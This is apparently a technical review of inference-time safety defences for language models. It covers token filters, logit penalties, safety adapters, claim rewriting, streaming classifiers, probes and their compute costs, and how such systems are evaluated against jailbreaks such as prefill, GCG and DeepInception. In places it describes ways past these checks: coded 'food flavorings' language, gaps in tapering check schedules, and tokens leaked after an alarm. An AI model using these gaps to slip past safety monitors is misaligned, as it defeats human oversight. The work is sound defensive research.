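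An operator could use the scorer without training it. Across the three jailbreaks in the table, the average success rate on Qwen was 9.7% with an untrained scorer and 6.9% with a trained one. Training made more difference on Mistral, whose alignment is weaker, lowering the rate from 12.6% to 2.2%. An untrained scorer could also reuse the writer's cached keys and values, while a trained one needs its own because its adapter changes the matrices that produce them.

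Re-checking at 20% of steps made generation take 1.48 times as long on ordinary instructions, compared with 1.12 times at 5%. Of 250 harmless XSTest prompts, SafeProbing refused 18 on Qwen and 11 on Mistral, which is low for a system in which a single bad score causes a refusal. At the higher rate, a 400-token answer gets about 80 re-checks. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm (an invented figure), about 8% of harmless answers of that length would end in a refusal. A trigger rule like Li and Kim's, with $\tau$ above 1, would reduce this risk.

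### Rejecting one word at a time

A halt discards a whole answer because of one passage. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, intervene on single tokens instead. Their safety score is a forecast. The value $V_t$ is the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the prompt and the text up to and including token $t$, if the base model writes the rest. The filter keeps only tokens whose value is at least $c$ and rescales their probabilities to add up to one:

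$$\pi_c(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}\{V_t \ge c\}}{Z_c}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the base model, the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for tokens that pass and 0 for the rest, and $Z_c$ is the total probability of the tokens that pass. Scoring the whole vocabulary would take too long, so the system works from samples.

1. Draw $K$ candidates for the next token from the base model.
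2. Estimate the value of each candidate in turn and accept the first that reaches $c$.
3. If none does, accept the candidate with the highest value.
4. Append the token and repeat until the answer ends.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked flat, and the answer so far is "The quickest way is to". The threshold is 0.6, and only four next words are possible. All the numbers are invented.

| Next word | Base probability | Value | Probability after filtering |
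|---|---|---|---|
| force | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |
| call | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| ask | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| break | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |

If the first draw is "force" and the second is "call", the system rejects "force", accepts "call" and ignores the remaining candidates. "Call" and "ask" pass with a combined base probability of 0.45, so the filter divides each word's probability by 0.45, and "call" stays twice as likely as "ask". The average value of the next word rises from 0.605 to 0.93.

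The last rule can still let a bad word through. Each draw has a 55% chance of failing, so with $K = 5$ all five fail about 5% of the time ($0.55^5$), and the system then accepts "force" or "break". With $K = 10$, all ten fail about 0.25% of the time.

### What the threshold guarantees

Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often the filter changes an answer that would have been safe anyway. If $p$ is the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely, then among its safe answers to that prompt, the share in which the value ever drops below $c$ is at most

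$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The proof tracks the odds that the answer will turn out unsafe. With $p = 0.9$ the odds start at 1 to 9, and for the value to fall below $c = 0.3$ they must rise above 7 to 3, a factor of 21. The factor by which the odds have risen at any point equals the probability of the text so far among unsafe answers divided by its probability among safe ones. Among safe answers, this ratio starts at one, and its expected next value always equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with these properties reaches 21 with a probability of at most 1 in 21. The filter therefore disturbs at most 4.8% of the safe answers to this prompt. For a prompt with $p = 0.5$ and the same threshold, the bound is 43%.

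This bound requires the true values, but a real system has only estimates from a small neural network that reads the base model's internal state, and errors in these estimates can break the bound. Einbinder and colleagues therefore use conformal risk control to set the threshold on held-out safe answers. In a simple version, an operator might collect 999 safe answers and record the lowest estimate in each. To disturb at most 5% of safe answers, the operator sets the threshold so that at most 49 of these lowest estimates fall below it, because $(49+1)/(999+1) = 5\%$. This 5% limit is then guaranteed for new prompts from the same source, however poor the estimates are. Poor estimates do force a lower threshold, so the system catches less harm.

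In the experiments, the measured rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the chosen target, but the safety gains came with high targets. With a target of 45%, the share of harmless answers on the HH-RLHF dataset rose from 84% to 93.5%. With a target of 85%, the share on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 76% to 93.5%. At that setting, the filter changes at least one word in most of the answers that were already safe. This does much less harm than refusing them, and the filtered answers stayed closer to the base model's than those of three other steering methods, with a similar running time. However, the guarantee is very weak when it allows intervention in 85% of safe answers.

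The safety figures also deserve some caution because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the training data and judged the final answers. If it consistently misses some kind of harm, the value network will learn to miss it too, and the final answers will still be scored as safe. Evaluating them with an independent judge would have been a better test.

More basically, the filter can only choose among words that the base model draws, which limits late refusals. These experiments used prompts from safety datasets, without a prefilled harmful opening. After such an opening, nearly every likely next word may have a low value. If a word that would begin a refusal has a probability of 1%, five draws will include it about 5% of the time. In most other cases, the system accepts the least bad word and continues. The filter is therefore weakest against prefill attacks, whereas a guiding phrase doesn't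 depend on the model drawing a word that begins a refusal.

### Making unsafe words less likely

A softer method changes the odds of every word without excluding any. Einbinder and colleagues compare their method against several that do this by multiplying each word's probability by $e^{\lambda V_t}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, and then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. With $\lambda = 2$ in the locked-flat example, the combined probability of "force" and "break" would fall from 55% to 27%.

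Errors in the estimates also affect filtering and reweighting differently. In the example, errors of up to 0.1 would not change which words the filter allows, because no word's value lies within 0.1 of the threshold, but they would shift all the reweighted probabilities somewhat. Reweighting has the advantage when many words have values near the threshold, because a small error can then make the filter exclude a good word or admit a bad one.

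When Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimates, the filter produced a higher share of harmless answers than one such reweighting method in 14 of 15 comparisons, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. On HH-RLHF, the filter's share was still 94.5% when the noise was twice as large as the estimates' own variation. Purely random scores would produce the same share as the base model, 84%, so the noisy estimates must still contain some real signal.

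Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Augmented Knowledge Fusion with Safety-Aware Decoding for Domain-Adaptive Question Answering*, use a penalty that switches on and off. Their system, KARMA, answers questions about services for elderly people. A classifier computes one rejection score, $P$, from the average internal state of the prompt, and another, $p_t$, from the current state at each generation step. If $o_t$ holds the logits for the next token, the system uses

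$$\tilde o_t = o_t - \lambda\big(\mathbf{1}[P > a] + \mathbf{1}[p_t > b]\big)\,m,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two limits and $m$ holds a learned penalty for each word in the vocabulary. The penalty is zero when both scores are below their limits, and it doubles when both are above. Suppose $\lambda m$ is 1.5 for "force" and 2 for "break" in the example. One alarm would cut the chance of "force" from 50% to 20%, and two alarms would cut it to 5%.

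A false alarm in the score for one step can disappear at the next step, but a false alarm in the score for the prompt penalises the same words until the answer ends. The penalties in $m$ also don't depend on context, so a word like "kill" would get the same penalty in an answer about murder as in one about a computer process.

The formula shows how a developer could combine a prompt score with a running score, but the experiments give little reason to prefer this design. On a private set of elderly-care questions, adding the safety-aware decoder raised the share of unsafe queries refused from 6.0% to 12.4%, so the system still did not refuse about seven in eight. Some of those answers may have become safer, which the refusal rate would not capture. Fu and colleagues report no jailbreak tests, false-refusal rate or computational overhead.

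### Switching to safer weights

If the base model rarely offers a refusal in the middle of an answer, a system can switch on extra weights trained to write one. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a LoRA adapter for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. At each step, a linear classifier estimates the answer's risk from the model's final-layer state. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the adapter turns on at the next step and stays on for eight steps. The count restarts each time the estimate exceeds 0.8 again.

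Suppose the risk first exceeds 0.8 at step 40. The model has already computed its probabilities for token 40, so that token still comes from the original weights. The adapter is then active for tokens 41 to 48. If there is another alarm at step 45, the adapter stays on through token 53. If there isn't, the model returns to the original weights at token 49.

The training examples resemble Qi and colleagues' recovery data. Ma and colleagues cut a harmful answer just before its first clearly risky token, then add a short transition such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. The classifier learns to flag the state at the cut, and the adapter learns to write the added text. In use, the one-step delay means the adapter takes over one token later than in these examples. The classifier was also trained only on the original model's states, so it may be less accurate at detecting whether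 the danger has passed, because the adapter is on at that point.

The following results are for Qwen3.5-9B. The safety average covers five benchmarks, including XSTest, and the general average covers three tests of visual understanding and reasoning. Higher scores are better.

| System | Safety average | XSTest | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.56 | 90.50 | 67.85 |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 90.50 | 67.64 |
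| Same adapter, always on | 89.41 | 81.33 | 60.44 |
| DPO | 88.85 | 86.89 | 44.95 |
| SafeProbing, as re-run by Ma and colleagues | 88.07 | 88.22 | 57.23 |

Keeping the adapter on all the time raised safety by half a point but lowered general ability by seven points, which supports switching it on only when needed. The 2.3-point gain over the original model is less certain. With a window of four steps instead of eight, the general average fell to 65.00, although a shorter window should disturb ordinary answers less. With twelve steps, the safety average dropped to 86.54, just below the original model's. Neither drop has an obvious explanation, so scores may vary by a couple of points, about the size of the gain, for reasons unrelated to the window.

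A separate test gives better evidence that the classifier responds to the answer and not just the prompt. Ma and colleagues paired safe and unsafe openings of answers to the same XSTest prompts. The classifier flagged 92% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of the openings it flagged were unsafe. Because both openings in a pair had the same prompt, the classifier could not have told them apart by reacting to alarming words in the prompt.

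The last row of the table conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' own results, which show almost no loss of general ability. The original model still writes the answers under SafeProbing, so the method can lower a general score only by stopping harmless answers. It would have to stop about one in six of the answers that would have earned credit to lower the score from 67.85 to 57.23. That is hard to reconcile with an XSTest score only two points below the original model's. The re-run may have used a threshold poorly suited to this model or departed from the original design in some other way. Until someone explains the gap, an operator should measure false halts on their own model before relying on either set of figures.

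### Going back and writing a passage again

A system can also delete the offending passage and try again. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) divides an answer into claims, which in practice are roughly sentences. A claim ends when it has reached a minimum length and the model gives a high enough probability to a full stop, a line break or a similar token. A guard model then checks the text so far. Unless its probability for "safe" exceeds its highest probability for any unsafe category by a set margin, the system deletes the latest claim and samples again.

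For example, if the guard gives 0.7 to "safe" and 0.2 to "violence", the difference is 0.5. The claim holds if the required margin is 0.4 but not if it is 0.6. If the system stays stuck for too long, it masks or adds noise to some of the cached keys and values so that the model writes something different.

A builder should set the margin from the formula, because Kang and colleagues' description doesn't match it. At a margin of 1.0, which they describe as strict enforcement, the rule would reject every claim, because the "safe" score can never exceed an unsafe category's score by more than 1.0. At a margin of 0, which they equate with ordinary decoding, the rule would still reject any claim for which an unsafe category scores at least as high as "safe".

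Kang and colleagues add a statistical guarantee. They run the system on a set of calibration prompts and average the risk, defined as one minus the guard's probability for "safe". Standard inequalities then give an upper bound on the true average risk that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 500 prompts, an average risk of 5% and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is between 7% and 8%. The inequalities in the proof concern averages, although the theorem's notation suggests a guarantee for every answer.

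The bound also depends on two assumptions. New prompts must come from the same source as the calibration prompts, which is no longer true when an attacker invents a new kind of prompt. The guard's estimate of harm must also be accurate, because the bound limits only that estimate. A system that rewrites each claim until it passes a guard will score well with that guard, even if the guard misses a whole category of harm. Kang and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

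In another theorem, they state that without the added noise, the method produces safe answers in the same proportions as the original model would if its unsafe answers were discarded. They assume that an answer with an unsafe beginning is always unsafe, but this assumption isn't enough. Suppose an answer has two claims, and the first is equally likely to be A or B, both safe. The second claim is safe 90% of the time after A, but only 10% of the time after B. Of the original model's safe answers, 90% begin with A. The rewriting method accepts either first claim and then resamples only the second, so only 50% of its answers begin with A.

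The method therefore chooses risky openings more often than it should and then has to recover from them. An accurate value filter would avoid this because it would give B a value of only 0.1 at the first step. Forecasting how the answer will end lets the system avoid a problem early, whereas checking finished claims detects it only after the model has written it.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on harmful requests with adversarial suffixes, and it had the lowest risk of the six methods they compared. It took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 when it reused the guard's cached computations. Generating ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and left a higher risk. The paper lists one of its two models as Llama-3.1-13B, a size that Meta did not release, so it is unclear which model they used. They measured risk and speed but not whether harmless answers stay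 useful.

### What the user sees, and what a false alarm costs

| Method | Can harmful text already have reached the user? | Does the user get a reason? | Can the answer recover from a false alarm? | Does the base model need retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes, anything written before the alarm | No | No | No, though training a separate scorer helps |
| Token filter (Einbinder and colleagues) | Only if every candidate fails or the estimates are wrong | No | Yes, with a different word | No, only a small value network |
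| Logit penalty (Fu and colleagues) | Yes, since unsafe words stay possible | Not from the penalty itself | Yes after a token alarm, no after a prompt alarm | Yes, through added modules |
| Adapter (Ma and colleagues) | Yes, up to and including the token at the alarm | Sometimes, in the transition | Partly, once the adapter switches off | No, only an adapter and a classifier |
| Rewriting (Kang and colleagues) | Not if the system withholds each claim until it passes | No | Yes, with a new claim | No, but it needs a guard model |

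The first column depends heavily on how the service displays its answers. Many chat services show each word as the model writes it, so a fixed refusal comes too late for anything already on the screen. Rewriting looks even stranger, because sentences would appear and then vanish. A service can avoid both problems by withholding text until it passes a check, but the user then waits longer for each piece.

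The methods that recover best from false alarms give the user the least indication that they have intervened. A filter may replace a word in a harmless answer without any sign. This hardly matters in a story, but in medical or legal advice an unmarked change of wording could alter the meaning, and a visible refusal might be safer. The adapter gives some indication, since a false alarm could leave "I should stop here" in the middle of an answer that then continues normally.

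Filtering and rewriting also have no procedure for when every attempt fails. The filter accepts the least bad candidate, and the rewriting loop has no limit on attempts. A builder could add such a procedure by inserting a guiding phrase or halting the answer after a fixed number of failures. The system would then correct small problems quietly and still refuse when the model has no safe way to continue.

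## How often to check and what the checks cost

A safety verdict covers only the text that existed at the last check. Running the [CLS] classifier after every token keeps the verdict current, but the model then processes about twice as many tokens while it writes. Checking less often saves computation but leaves parts of the answer unchecked. Some other designs largely avoid this trade-off by using a classifier small enough to run at every token.

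### The cost of one re-check

A re-check runs one extra token, [CLS], through all the model's layers in a single forward pass. It reuses the cached keys and values of the prompt and the answer, and replaces the old keys and values of [CLS] in the cache with the new ones.

Nearly all the computation in a re-check is multiplication by the model's weights. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) uses a common estimate of $2N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ parameters, so a re-check on a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 14 billion operations. Attention adds roughly $4Ldw$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the number of entries in a token's state and $w$ the number of tokens in the window. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and 4,096 entries per state, so a ten-token window adds about 5 million operations, or 0.04%.

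The size of the window hardly affects the amount of computation. Li and Kim rate the computation for windows of 10, 20 and 30 tokens as "very low", "low" and "moderate", but they did not measure it. By the estimate above, going from 10 tokens to 30 adds less than 0.1% to the computation for a re-check. Keeping a 500-token query in the window would add about 2%, so saving computation is a weak reason to drop the query.

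This estimate assumes that the system does not recompute earlier answer tokens. Those tokens attended to an older [CLS] state, so their cached keys and values are slightly out of date after each re-check. Updating them would require reprocessing the whole answer. Li and Kim plot the extra computation on a scale that ends at one extra token per generated token, which suggests that they recompute only [CLS].

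### Computation, memory and waiting time

The overhead ratio is the number of extra tokens processed for re-checks divided by the number of tokens generated. Thirty re-checks of one token each during a 300-token answer give a ratio of 0.10. The ratio leaves out the prompt, which the model also processes. With a 1,000-token prompt, those 30 re-checks would add about 2% to the total number of tokens.

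The checks also affect memory use, how long each user waits, and how many answers the server can produce per second (its throughput). The [CLS] design needs little extra memory. In Llama-2-7B, one token's keys and values take up about half a megabyte at 16-bit precision, and each re-check overwrites the same space.

Li and Kim state that their method adds no computation time because it "operates in parallel with existing strategies", but they report no timings. Whether the claim holds depends on how busy the server is and how it runs the check.

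To generate a token, a graphics processor has to read the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. Suppose it can read 1,000 gigabytes per second and perform 100 trillion operations per second (round, invented numbers). A seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so reading it takes 14 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.14 milliseconds. The processor could do the arithmetic for about 100 tokens in the time it needs to read the weights once. Servers use this spare capacity to generate tokens for many conversations in the same pass.

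With a single user, nearly all the processor's arithmetic capacity is idle, so the system can process [CLS] in the same pass as the newest answer token, and the pass still takes about 14 milliseconds. The verdict arrives with the prediction for the next word, in time to affect it. Li and Kim's claim is essentially right in this case. But if the re-check runs as a separate pass, the processor has to read all the weights again, so checking after every token would double the time for a 300-token answer from 4.2 to 8.4 seconds.

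With 100 conversations, the processor has no spare arithmetic capacity. Checking after every token raises the load to 200 tokens per pass, which takes 28 milliseconds, so the operator must either let users wait twice as long or buy twice as many processors. At an overhead ratio of 0.14, the pass takes about 16 milliseconds. Under these assumptions, checking adds no delay for up to 50 conversations if it happens after every token, or up to about 88 at a ratio of 0.14.

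Spare arithmetic capacity is less predictable on real servers. Processing a long new prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, so spare capacity can run out with far fewer conversations. Long conversations leave more capacity spare, because the arithmetic units sit idle while the processor reads cached keys and values, about half a gigabyte per 1,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B. A [CLS] token that attends to ten cached tokens adds very little reading, which is a better argument for short windows than the number of operations. An operator should measure the delay at peak load, since a test with one user would show almost none.

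### Li and Kim's four schedules

Li and Kim compared four schedules on their Llama and Mistral models:

- one check at the initial step only;
- a re-check every 10 steps;
- frequent re-checks at first, then fewer and fewer until they stop;
- a re-check at every step.

The tapering schedule, which the paper calls "annealing", had an attack success rate close to that of checking at every step, with an overhead ratio below 0.2. The abstract's "less than 0.2x overhead" is based on this result. The paper does not specify how quickly the checks become less frequent or when they stop.

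Li and Kim compared schedules on direct requests and prefill attacks from AdvBench and HEx-PHI. The first verdict can catch most of these attacks, because their queries are openly harmful. The scale of the plots suggests that even a single initial check kept the attack success rate in the low single digits. These tests are therefore too easy to show much about the value of re-checks. DeepInception would have been more informative, because its nested stories often get past the first verdict, but Li and Kim did not include it in this comparison.

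Early re-checks probably provide most of the protection against DeepInception too. At a threshold of 0.5, the average wake-up step was about 13, when a tapering schedule still checks often. At a threshold of 0.2, it was 79, when re-checks may be much further apart. An operator who lowers the threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore need to taper more slowly.

### A schedule for a 300-token answer

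Consider an invented tapering schedule with the ten-token window that Li and Kim use after a benign first verdict.

| Part of the answer | Re-checks | Number of re-checks | Tokens that never enter a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–20 | After every token | 20 | 0 |
| Tokens 21–100 | After every 5th token | 16 | 0 |
| Tokens 101–200 | After every 20th token | 5 | 50 |
| Tokens 201–300 | None | 0 | 100 |

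The 41 re-checks give an overhead ratio of $41/300 \approx 0.14$, below 0.2. The classifier never reads the last 100 tokens. It also skips half of the 100 before them, because a re-check after token 120 covers tokens 111 to 120 and the next covers tokens 131 to 140. The states of later tokens carry some information about the skipped ones, but the classifier never checks half of the answer directly.

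This conflicts with the design's aim of catching harm that appears late in an answer. An attacker could ask for a long, harmless introduction and put the harmful request after it. Anyone who can run the model could find out by experiment when the checks stop.

The overhead ratio also doesn't show how much of a long answer goes unchecked. Only 36 of the 41 re-checks fall within a 100-token answer, so its ratio is 0.36 rather than the 0.41 that all 41 would give. For a 1,000-token answer the ratio is 0.04, but the classifier checks nothing after token 200. With any schedule that stops at a fixed point, the ratio falls as answers get longer because a larger share of the text goes unchecked.

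The system can keep checking until the end of the answer and still keep the ratio below 0.2. If it re-checks after every 10th token from token 100 to the end, it makes 56 re-checks, for a ratio of 0.19, and every token enters a window. As answers get longer, the ratio falls towards 0.10. Checking after every 10th token from the start lowers the ratio to 0.10, but the system then responds more slowly at the opening, where many attacks begin.

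Choosing the re-check positions at random, as SafeProbing does for 20% of steps, also prevents an attacker from planning around predictable gaps. However, some answers will contain long unchecked stretches by chance.

### When the system waits for several verdicts

Spacing out the re-checks also slows down a trigger rule that needs several malicious verdicts in a row. Suppose the classifier flags harmful text at the first opportunity and keeps flagging it. With a re-check after every $g$ tokens, up to $g-1$ tokens can follow the first harmful one before a re-check takes place. The system then needs $\tau - 1$ more verdicts, each $g$ tokens apart. The longest wait is

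$$(g-1) + (\tau-1)g = \tau g - 1 \text{ tokens.}$$

With $\tau = 3$, that is 2 tokens if the system checks after every token, 14 if it checks every 5 tokens, 29 if every 10, and 59 if every 20. Fifty-nine tokens are enough for several steps of instructions.

In the invented tapering schedule, the trigger rule offers no protection against harm that begins after token 160, even though re-checks continue until token 200. The rule requires three malicious verdicts. If harm begins at token 150, those verdicts come at tokens 160, 180 and 200, and the third triggers a refusal. If harm begins at token 165, only the re-checks at 180 and 200 remain, so there is no third verdict and the guiding phrase is never inserted.

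| Schedule for 300 tokens | Overhead ratio | Tokens that never enter a window | Longest wait with $\tau = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 0 | 300 | No trigger |
| After every 10th token | 0.10 | 0 | 29 tokens |
| Tapering to none | 0.14 | 150 | 59 tokens, and no trigger for harm after token 160 |
| Tapering to every 10th token | 0.19 | 0 | 29 tokens |
| After every token | 1.00 | 0 | 2 tokens |

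All the waits apply only if the answer doesn't end first. If the classifier re-checks after every 10th token, it can't give three verdicts on harm that starts in the last 20 tokens.

A builder can shorten the wait by having the system re-check after every token once a verdict is malicious, until it gets either three malicious verdicts in a row or a benign one. With a normal spacing of 20 tokens and $\tau = 3$, this reduces the longest wait from 59 tokens to 21 and adds at most two re-checks each time. Each of the three verdicts also covers a new token, even when the window around the transition point is short.

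### A small guard model that reads every token

A separate guard model can check an answer as the main model writes it. If it caches its own keys and values, it processes each token once, so its computation relative to the main model's is roughly

$$\frac{N_{\text{guard}}}{N_{\text{model}}}.$$

The earlier guard *HaloGuard* 1.0 outputs its verdict as text, so checking at every position would multiply the computation by the length of the label. *HaloGuard 2.0* puts a linear head on a model with 0.8 billion parameters and gives a verdict for every prefix in a single pass over the answer. When run alongside a model with 7 billion parameters, the guard adds about 11% to the computation. The invented tapering schedule adds about 14% during generation and skips half the answer.

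The guard's relative overhead shrinks as the main model grows. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the same guard adds only about 1%, while each [CLS] re-check still takes a full pass through the large model, so the overhead of [CLS] stays at 14%. [CLS] compares better on long prompts because a guard has to read the prompt as well. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer, the 41 re-checks add about 3% to the total, while the guard adds 11% with the smaller model and 1% with the larger one. The guard also needs 1.6 gigabytes of memory for its weights at 16-bit precision, plus a cache for each conversation.

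These percentages estimate only computation, not accuracy. A small guard may miss harm that the main model's own states reveal, but size alone seems to help only a little. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results for three sizes of guard that write their verdicts. Average F1 on English answers rose from 82.0 with 0.6 billion parameters to 83.9 with 8 billion. By the formula above, the smallest guard would add about 9% to the computation of a seven-billion-parameter model, and the largest would more than double it. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard classifies each token during generation, with separate heads for the prompt and the answer.

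When a guard checks every token, it is tempting to act on its first alarm. *NExT-Guard* does this in its comparisons, which include the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, counting an answer as unsafe if the guard raises an alarm at any point. This minimises the delay, but every check is another chance for a false alarm.

### What streaming classifiers cost in practice

Anthropic has published measured costs for classifiers that guard its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers. They generated the training examples, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from written rules about permitted and prohibited content. The answer classifier is a language model with a linear head that predicts, at each token, whether the full answer will be harmful. If its score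 crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

The two classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. That increase depends on the sizes of the classifiers and of the model they guard, so it isn't directly comparable to Li and Kim's ratio of 0.2, which measures extra tokens on attack prompts. In automated tests with new jailbreaks, the guarded system refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

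An operator also has to measure the time from a verdict to the last word the user receives, counting any words already waiting in the server's output queue. During an early test of the system, a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the answer classifier had flagged harmful content. The overhead figures would not have revealed this fault.

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could evade the two separate classifiers by using coded language. For example, a model might refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and the answer would look harmless to a classifier that had not read the prompt. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. The change increased the classifiers' computation by 50%, because a larger model had to read the answers.

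The finding suggests that a [CLS] classifier could miss harmful answers if it drops the query after a benign first verdict. The internal states of the answer tokens may still encode what "food flavorings" means, since the main model can interpret the code, but this needs testing. Keeping the query in the window adds very little computation to a [CLS] re-check, whereas the extra computation in Anthropic's system came from running a larger classifier on the answers.

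### Running the cheap check first

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the cost by using classifiers in two stages. A cheap classifier reads every exchange, and a more accurate one reads only those that the first finds suspicious. If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange and the first passes on a share $q$, the average cost is

$$c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

In the first version, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the more accurate second-stage one and passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it. Average compute was therefore $0.33c_2 + 0.10c_2 = 0.43c_2$, where $c_2$ is the compute used by the second classifier. The first stage accounted for 77% of that total, so further savings had to come from reducing its compute.

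They replaced it with a linear probe on the internal states that the main model computes anyway. For a 27-billion-parameter model, they estimate that a probe on all layers takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate four-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion. When the probe is the first stage and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the average computation is about $0.055c_2$, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the eightfold reduction they report.

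Single tokens can produce misleading scores, so the probe averages its logits over time. During training, the smoothed logit at token $t$ is the mean over the latest $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

One stray logit of 8 among fifteen zeros gives an average of only 0.5. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number per conversation.

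Training also gives more weight to the positions where the probe's harm score is highest. A harmful answer and a harmless one can share the same opening, and equal weights would push the probe towards a score of one half on that opening. Unequal weights let it score the opening as harmless and still learn to flag the harmful part that follows.

In tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did better than the low-compute external classifier and nearly as well as the accurate one. This partly offsets the poor results that *Any-Depth Alignment* reported for probes on ordinary answer tokens. Those probes used one layer at a time. The best version here used every layer and let through about 1.4% of attacks, and versions with fewer layers did worse. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, which is tolerable in a first stage because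 an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

When an exchange reaches the second stage, the final system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The table gives the computation for each version of the classifiers relative to the separate prompt and answer classifiers, which are set at 100. A "serious vulnerability" is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about dangerous weapons.

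| Classifiers | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap external classifier, then an accurate one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

The counts are too small to rank the last three versions by safety, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests. But the counts show no sign that reducing the computation weakened the protection. Staging accounted for only part of the reduction. The third version cut computation by a factor of 5.4 in total, and a newer accurate classifier alone contributed a factor of three.

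Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total of roughly 1% extra computation when the final system guards Claude Opus 4.0. This is consistent with the other figures, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%. The month-long trial used traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. If that model takes less computation to run, the extra share would be higher, because the second-stage classifier stays the same size.

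Google also uses probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a team's work on adding them to production deployments of Gemini.

A builder could apply the same staging to the [CLS] design. A probe would score every answer token, and a high score would trigger a [CLS] re-check. If 5% of tokens triggered one, the overhead ratio would be about 0.05, lower than for any of the repeated schedules in the 300-token example, and the probe would still cover the last part of the answer. But the probe must catch nearly all harm, because [CLS] would never check the passages that the probe misses. A few re-checks at random positions would guard against such misses and let the operator estimate how often they occur.

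## Testing whether refusals hold under attack

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attack, the requests and the judge as well as on the defence. Li and Kim report very low rates for the [CLS] system against many kinds of attack, and its lead over ordinary fine-tuning is far too large to be explained by the choice of tests. Its lead over the best alternatives is less certain. They did not test it against an attacker who tries to fool the classifier.

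### The attacks

Li and Kim's tests cover these families:

- Direct requests ask for something harmful without disguise.
- Prefill attacks supply a compliant opening for the answer.
- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters that makes a compliant answer more likely when added to the request.
- AutoDAN also searches automatically, but for prompts that read like ordinary language.
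- The adversarial prompts in the ALERT benchmark add misleading text before or after a request, alter some of its tokens, or give the model a role to play.
- DeepInception hides the request inside nested layers of fiction.
- PAP (persuasive adversarial prompting) uses techniques of persuasion, such as emotional appeals.
- Decoding attacks leave the prompt alone and sample many answers at different settings of randomness.

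The searches take a lot of computing time, so Li and Kim ran GCG on only 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. For AutoDAN, they reused prompts optimised on Meta's official chat model, so those prompts were not tailored to the [CLS] system.

### Results on Llama-2-7B

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for four versions of Llama-2-7B. The fine-tuned model used the same training examples as the [CLS] system, and the DPO model was then trained on additional preference pairs from ALERT. Meta trained the official chat model with RLHF on its own data.

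| Test | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and DPO | Official chat model | [CLS] system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, prefill | 92.7 | 12.1 | 39.6 | 0.4 |
| HEx-PHI, prefill | 92.7 | 21.5 | 60.9 | 1.2 |
| HarmBench, GCG | 41 | 14 | 28 | 0 |
| AdvBench, decoding attack | 89 | 0 | 87 | 0 |
| MaliciousInstruct, decoding attack | 98 | 0 | 83 | 0 |
| ALERT, role play | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ALERT, added suffix | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0 |

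The prefill results are the strongest evidence for the method. The attack succeeded on 2 of 520 AdvBench requests (an ASR of 0.4%) and 4 of 330 HEx-PHI requests (1.2%). Two other compliant openings succeeded at most once on either benchmark.

On their project page, Li and Kim highlight a fall in attack success rate (ASR) from 93% to 1%. That compares the system with ordinary fine-tuning, the weakest of the three alternatives. Compared with DPO, the system cut the prefill ASR by a factor of about 30 on AdvBench and 18 on HEx-PHI. These gains are large but smaller than the "two orders of magnitude" they claim in the paper over DPO for prefill and GCG attacks.

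We can't calculate such a ratio for the GCG result, because zero successes in 100 attempts doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the attack worked 3% of the time, all 100 attempts would still fail in about one test out of 20, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. The DPO model's 14 successes are compatible with a true rate of roughly 8% to 22%, so the [CLS] system very probably resists GCG better, though by an uncertain amount.

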